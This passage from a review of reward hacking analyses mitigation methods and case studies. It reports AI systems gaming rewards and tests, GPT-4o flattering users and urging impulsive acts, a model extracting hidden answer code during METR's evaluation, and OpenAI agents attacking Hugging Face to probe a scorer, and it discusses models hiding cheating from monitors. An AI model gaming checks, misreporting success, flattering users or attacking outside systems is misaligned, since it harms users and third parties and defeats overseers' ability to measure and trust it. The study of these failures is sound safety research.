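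Either way, the finding suggests that a faulty reward can do wider harm. If a coding model passes tests by a trick, it might also behave worse when nobody is running tests, in addition to writing a few bad programs.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Gao and colleagues found that adding the usual KL penalty to reinforcement learning made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance. The penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would have. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

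Other measures of distance may work better. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed one based on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes and extends their method, which starts from a reference policy, such as an existing system that works acceptably. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the actions that the reference policy takes. For other actions, the proxy can be wrong by any amount.

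The method maximises

average proxy reward − σ √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. If the reference policy takes an action with frequency p and the new policy takes it with frequency q, then χ² is the sum of q²/p over all actions, minus 1. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty.

Dividing by p makes χ² much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare actions. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a system shifted 0.1% of its behaviour to one-in-a-trillion outputs. The KL divergence was about 0.02, but √χ² was about 1,000.

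The earlier system with three answers shows how the penalty works. A was the best answer, while C, the worst, was rare but had the highest proxy score. The proxy's correlation with true quality was 0.88 over ordinary output. The √χ² is about 1 for a policy that always gives A and 7 for one that always gives C. C's proxy score is 1.25 standard deviations above average, and A's is 0.97 above. After the penalty, A is worth +0.48 and C −2.09. The best policy by this formula gives A about 95% of the time and C about 5%, and its average quality is 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the best of four.

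Liu and colleagues use the same information more cautiously. They consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. This leads them to maximise

r P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Subtracting P² removes the part of the shift that the proxy itself accounts for, so the penalty applies only to the rest. If the true reward really has correlation r, and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, the true gain is at least as large as this expression.

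With three answers, exactly two sets of true qualities have the right average, spread and correlation. In one, A has a quality of 0.9 and C has 0.4, as in the original example. In the other, A has 0.85 and C has 1.43. The robust method cannot distinguish between them, so it gives C 4.5% of the time, and the average quality of its answers is 0.88 in both cases. This protects the system if C is bad, but if C is outstanding, the system misses most of the available gain.

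Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's in tests on five simulated environments. This is not very surprising, because their method optimises the worst case. Its average true reward was also higher, and varied less, over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative.

Neither method needs to measure the true payoff during training, but both need a value for r, and estimating it reliably requires some knowledge of the true payoff. Someone who judges 100 random answers from the three-answer system has a 13% chance of never seeing C. They would then calculate the correlation from A and B alone and get exactly 1, so the penalty would vanish and both methods would choose C every time. Both methods also need a reasonably good reference policy. If the reference makes a harmful mistake half the time, a policy that stays close to it will also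 make that mistake often.

### Discounting rewards that look doubtful

Another approach is to trust a reward less when there are signs that it may be wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) uses two signs: disagreement among several networks that each estimate an action's value, and disagreement among people who rate the action. When either is high, a filter reduces the reward's influence on what the program learns.

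Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with other methods in simple grid simulations, and few safety violations even with considerable noise in the ratings. But the ratings came from three simulated annotators. Singha also proves that learning with the filter converges to a single set of values, but not that those values are close to the true ones.

The method doesn't require the true payoff, but it assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where uncertainty is high. This is plausible for actions that the program has seldom tried, but less so for a reward that is consistently wrong. The earlier learner whose reward omitted failures valued an act at 7 when its true value was −5. Several networks trained on the same reward would all approach 7 with experience, so they would stop disagreeing but still be wrong. Raters who saw only the successes would agree too.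 Disagreement among value estimates is therefore good evidence of an estimation error but much weaker evidence of a misspecified payoff.

The same filter also reduces the influence of accurate rewards for unusual actions. A program that finds a rare but excellent solution may be slow to adopt it because the networks' estimates of its value still differ.

Ensembles of reward models apply a similar idea to the proxy itself. Developers train several models to predict human preferences and combine their scores conservatively. If three models give one answer scores of 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 9 and 2, both answers average 7. A rule that uses the lowest score prefers the first answer, whose rating could not have come from one model's mistake alone.

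The protection fails when the models make the same mistake. If all three learned from people who preferred long answers, they may all give a long, empty answer a 9. Wahi warns that repeated optimisation can find such shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Wahi cites, state in their paper's subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Developers can build an ensemble without knowing the true payoff, but they need it to find errors that all the models share. They also pay to train and run every extra model.

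### Penalising known exploits

If designers know how a program could cheat, they can penalise that behaviour directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this in a small simulation where the proxy reward deliberately differs from the true reward. A cleaning robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells. It can carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts the pieces of dirt delivered to the bin.

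Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. A robot that covered all the dirt had an average proxy score of 24.0 and delivered nothing. One that delivered dirt scored almost the same, 23.9, and made 3.6 deliveries on average. The proxy therefore gave a learner no incentive to deliver dirt.

A program trained on the proxy learned to cover dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each piece the robot covered and each piece it was still carrying at the end. Covering dirt raised the proxy by only 1, so it now brought a net loss. In the final test, the program trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

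Osei concludes that the penalty removed both kinds of cheating, but the reported total still includes one penalty. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the run with a piece it had picked up but not delivered. The figures for the first program don't quite agree either. Its final proxy score implies that three dirty cells had stopped looking dirty, but the accounting lists only two.

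Besides the penalty, the second program had demonstrations of proper cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience had overwritten the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the program without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty discouraged covering but that the demonstrations were important for teaching delivery. The test used a single layout, so it doesn't show whether the program would clean properly in other layouts.

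Osei's most exact result is an accounting identity. Over any run in this grid,

rise in proxy score = pieces delivered + pieces covered or left in hand

The penalty counts exactly the last two items. If it were 1 per piece instead of 2, the total proxy reward minus the penalty would equal the true reward, ignoring the extra hints Osei used to speed up learning. Osei emphasises that the program never receives the true reward, but the designer has supplied the same information in another form. The designer can do this only by knowing every way in which the proxy and the purpose can differ.

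The identity also implies that if a strict limit allowed at most one such trick per run, a rise of 3 in the proxy score would have to include at least two real deliveries. Osei derived this result but did not test a program under such a limit.

In more complicated settings, designers may know only some of the exploits. Sahoo and Shenk suggest repairing their legal reward by asking for the answer first, ending the reward for length before responses reach the token limit, or penalising responses without an answer. None of these repairs requires knowing which answer is right, although a reward for correctness would. They estimate that a correctness reward would need to be worth about 2 points before a short correct answer could compete with a long response that gives no answer.

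Without a reward for correctness, a model could satisfy the other repairs by starting every response with "Answer: Yes" and filling the remaining space with citations.

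## Observation of AI systems and ranking algorithms in use

In the experiments on artificial learners, researchers could score each run by both the proxy and the true payoff. A company that runs a chatbot or a news feed can measure only proxies, and outsiders often don't know what the system's training rewarded. When something goes wrong, outsiders have to infer the cause from the developer's account, surveys of users, or the system's behavior in tests.

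### Flawed rewards and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. It mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and keeps cases that came up while researchers were trying to do something else. Because the accounts were chosen for being surprising, they can't show how common such behaviour is, but they help distinguish its causes.

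Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed. For example, a program rewarded for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average but never finished the race. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the environment allows something the designers hadn't thought to forbid. In a game of hide-and-seek, the play area had no boundary, and programs rewarded for staying hidden learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it.

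One kind calls for changing the reward and the other for changing the environment. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between them is fuzzy, and the hide-and-seek researchers changed both, adding outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area. In either case the payoff is misspecified, because an unwanted act scores higher than the intended one.

A program learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a simulation that another neural network had learned from the real game, and it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. The program was correctly rewarded for surviving, but the simulation was wrong about situations far from its training data. More data from those situations might have corrected the simulation, so this is closer to an estimation error than to a wrong reward.

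The change that fixes a fault can also show what caused it. A program playing Pokémon Red received a reward for every new screen it saw, and it stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly different images. Its developer then required a larger difference before a screen counted as new, and the program began exploring the rest of the map. Only the reward had changed, so the reward was almost certainly the problem.

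People who supply the reward can make the same kind of mistake. In another case, human judges watched a robot hand through a single camera and rewarded it when it seemed to be holding an object. The program learned to put the hand between the camera and the object. The researchers could add visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but it is harder to help people judge whether a chatbot has given them good advice.

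### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

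OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

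Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. With a weight of 0.2 on the ratings and 0.8 on the primary signal, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If two changes each move another 0.1 of the weight to the ratings, the scores become 6.8 and 7.2, and training starts to favour flattery. Either change alone would leave the honest answer ahead, 7.1 to 6.9, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

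Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually indicate whether a response was good. But a user with a rash plan may prefer encouragement to a warning, and they rate the response before they find out how the plan turns out, so in effect the rating ignores all later consequences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The stakes were higher than OpenAI had allowed for, because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

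OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so it had much the same weakness as the new training signal.

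The evidence favours a wrong reward over the other explanations. If the model had merely misjudged what users would approve of, the trial should have shown that users disliked it, and more ratings would have corrected the error. Goal misgeneralisation also fits poorly, because the model in use still earned the kind of approval that its training had rewarded. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, which gives an independent standard for calling the result wrong.

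It is less certain which part of the reward was at fault. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so unlike the Pokémon repair, it couldn't isolate the effect of any single change. Retraining the model with every change except the thumbs signal would have been a better test, but OpenAI reports no such test in either of its accounts. It also gives no measure of how much the update harmed users, so the size of the loss in true payoff is unknown.

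### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social networks commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply, share or linger. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including spending at least two minutes on a tweet. But people may reply to a post because it infuriates them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic ranking with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random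 order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and main analysis.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

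Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political choices less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. These differences are small. If the ratings were normally distributed, users would rate a random tweet picked by the algorithm above a random recent one about 52% of the time, and a political one about 45% of the time. The increase in anger was larger, though the algorithm's tweets also made readers a little happier. They made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

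The audit didn't measure engagement, so Milli and colleagues rely on Twitter's internal experiments, in which the ranked timeline made users spend more time on the platform than the chronological one did. Bad predictions of engagement can lead a ranking algorithm to promote unwanted tweets, and choosing the highest predictions makes this more likely, as the optimizer's curse implies. The extra time on the platform suggests that Twitter's algorithm predicts engagement reasonably well, so a wrong reward explains the political result better than a wrong estimate does. However, time on the platform is not the same as the ten predicted kinds of engagement, and the audit didn't check each prediction. Goal misgeneralisation is barely relevant, because the designers explicitly chose engagement as the goal.

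Whether the reward was wrong depends on whose purpose counts. If Twitter's aim was to keep people on the site, the algorithm served that aim. The payoff is misspecified only if the aim was to show users what they would choose on reflection, or to serve some wider public good. Milli and colleagues have shown that two measures of what users want differ, but someone must still decide which is closer to the true payoff.

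As an alternative to the algorithm, the researchers took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore also an incomplete measure if the aim includes a healthy public debate. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those less hostile to opponents, they greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more of their own side.

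The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and the audit covered only one point in time. The audit may understate the algorithm's long-run influence, because users tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and authors may learn to write what it promotes. But a study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months, so the immediate reactions in the Twitter audit may not last.

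### A test score that depended on how to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled long software tasks. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the estimated time people would need for tasks the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

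METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
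|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts the cheats as failures, 40% if the tester leaves them out and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. These tasks would be too long for the model under the first two methods but within its time horizon under the third.

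None of the three treatments shows whether the model could have solved those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR said it didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

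METR also uses the score as a proxy. It wants to measure the model's ability, which it normally infers from how many tasks the model completes. A model that gets high scores without doing the work fails the task and also makes that measurement unreliable.

These results don't show why the model cheats. Its training may have rewarded similar exploits, which would be a wrong reward. Or training may have rewarded only honest solutions but left the model with the goal of passing the checks, which would be goal misgeneralisation. The model could also have misjudged how likely a cheat was to be accepted. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to examine what the training rewarded, but METR's evaluation dealt mainly with what the model could do. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because OpenAI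 had the right to review and approve the published account, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide its cheating. METR credits OpenAI with the safeguard of not training against the model's written reasoning. If OpenAI penalised suspicious reasoning, the reward would favour models that don't write their suspicious thoughts down, which are harder to monitor.

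*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work published in November, addresses part of the counting problem. Its auditors count an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands themselves show the purpose, and they record ambiguous cases and false claims of success separately. They don't require an incriminating statement from the model, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. This makes the counts more comparable between models. The audit classifies what the models did but doesn't establish what in their training led to it.

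### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about training comes from a much more serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After an investigation, METR (2026) concluded in August that the agents did this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

That reading replaced an earlier one. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts that OpenAI initially reported that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, and adds that they also aimed to make their results appear legitimate. If the apparent motive can change this much within weeks, other early explanations of such incidents deserve some caution.

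According to Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*, OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier training run in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software. The agent instead copied the hidden original and was rewarded because the output was correct. This is direct evidence of a wrong reward, which METR's June evaluation doesn't provide. It doesn't show how much that reward contributed to the attack, since one rewarded shortcut is a tiny part of a model's training. But the spread of misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments makes it at least plausible that the reward contributed.

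Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. Under the test's scoring, an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the behaviour.

The arithmetic supports Knox's analysis of the scoring rule. If success scores 1 and both honest failure and getting caught cheating score 0, an agent that can't solve a task gains from cheating whenever it has any chance of getting away with it. If getting caught lost the agent 1 point, cheating would raise its expected score only if the chance of success was above 50%. With a 4-point penalty, the chance would have to exceed 80%. Mint reports that 198 of the 898 tasks were practically impossible, so an honest agent had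 nothing to gain on more than a fifth of the test. But a scoring rule can influence agents during a test only if they know it or expect it from their training, and Knox's analysis doesn't establish that they did.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune in July (2026) that the system had followed the goal it was set in an unexpected way and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". His view counts against goal misgeneralisation. It fits better if the goal was a high score than if the goal was to demonstrate hacking skill on the assigned tasks, because an agent that studies the scorer has put the score ahead of the skill.

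This is a case of wrong reward if training often rewarded the agents for satisfying the scorer by illegitimate means, since they then learned what they were trained to do. If training nearly always rewarded only honest work, it is goal misgeneralisation, because the agents drew the wrong lesson from a mostly sound reward. The rewarded copying shows that the training was not entirely sound, but the public accounts don't include how often such rewards occurred.

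The Decoder reported that METR had already called on AI companies to log incidents of this kind and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. A company that has kept copies of a model from different stages of training could also run the same tests on copies from before and after the faulty rewards. The wrong reward would be the likelier cause if the interest in scorers appeared only in the later copies. An interest already present in the earlier copies would need another explanation.
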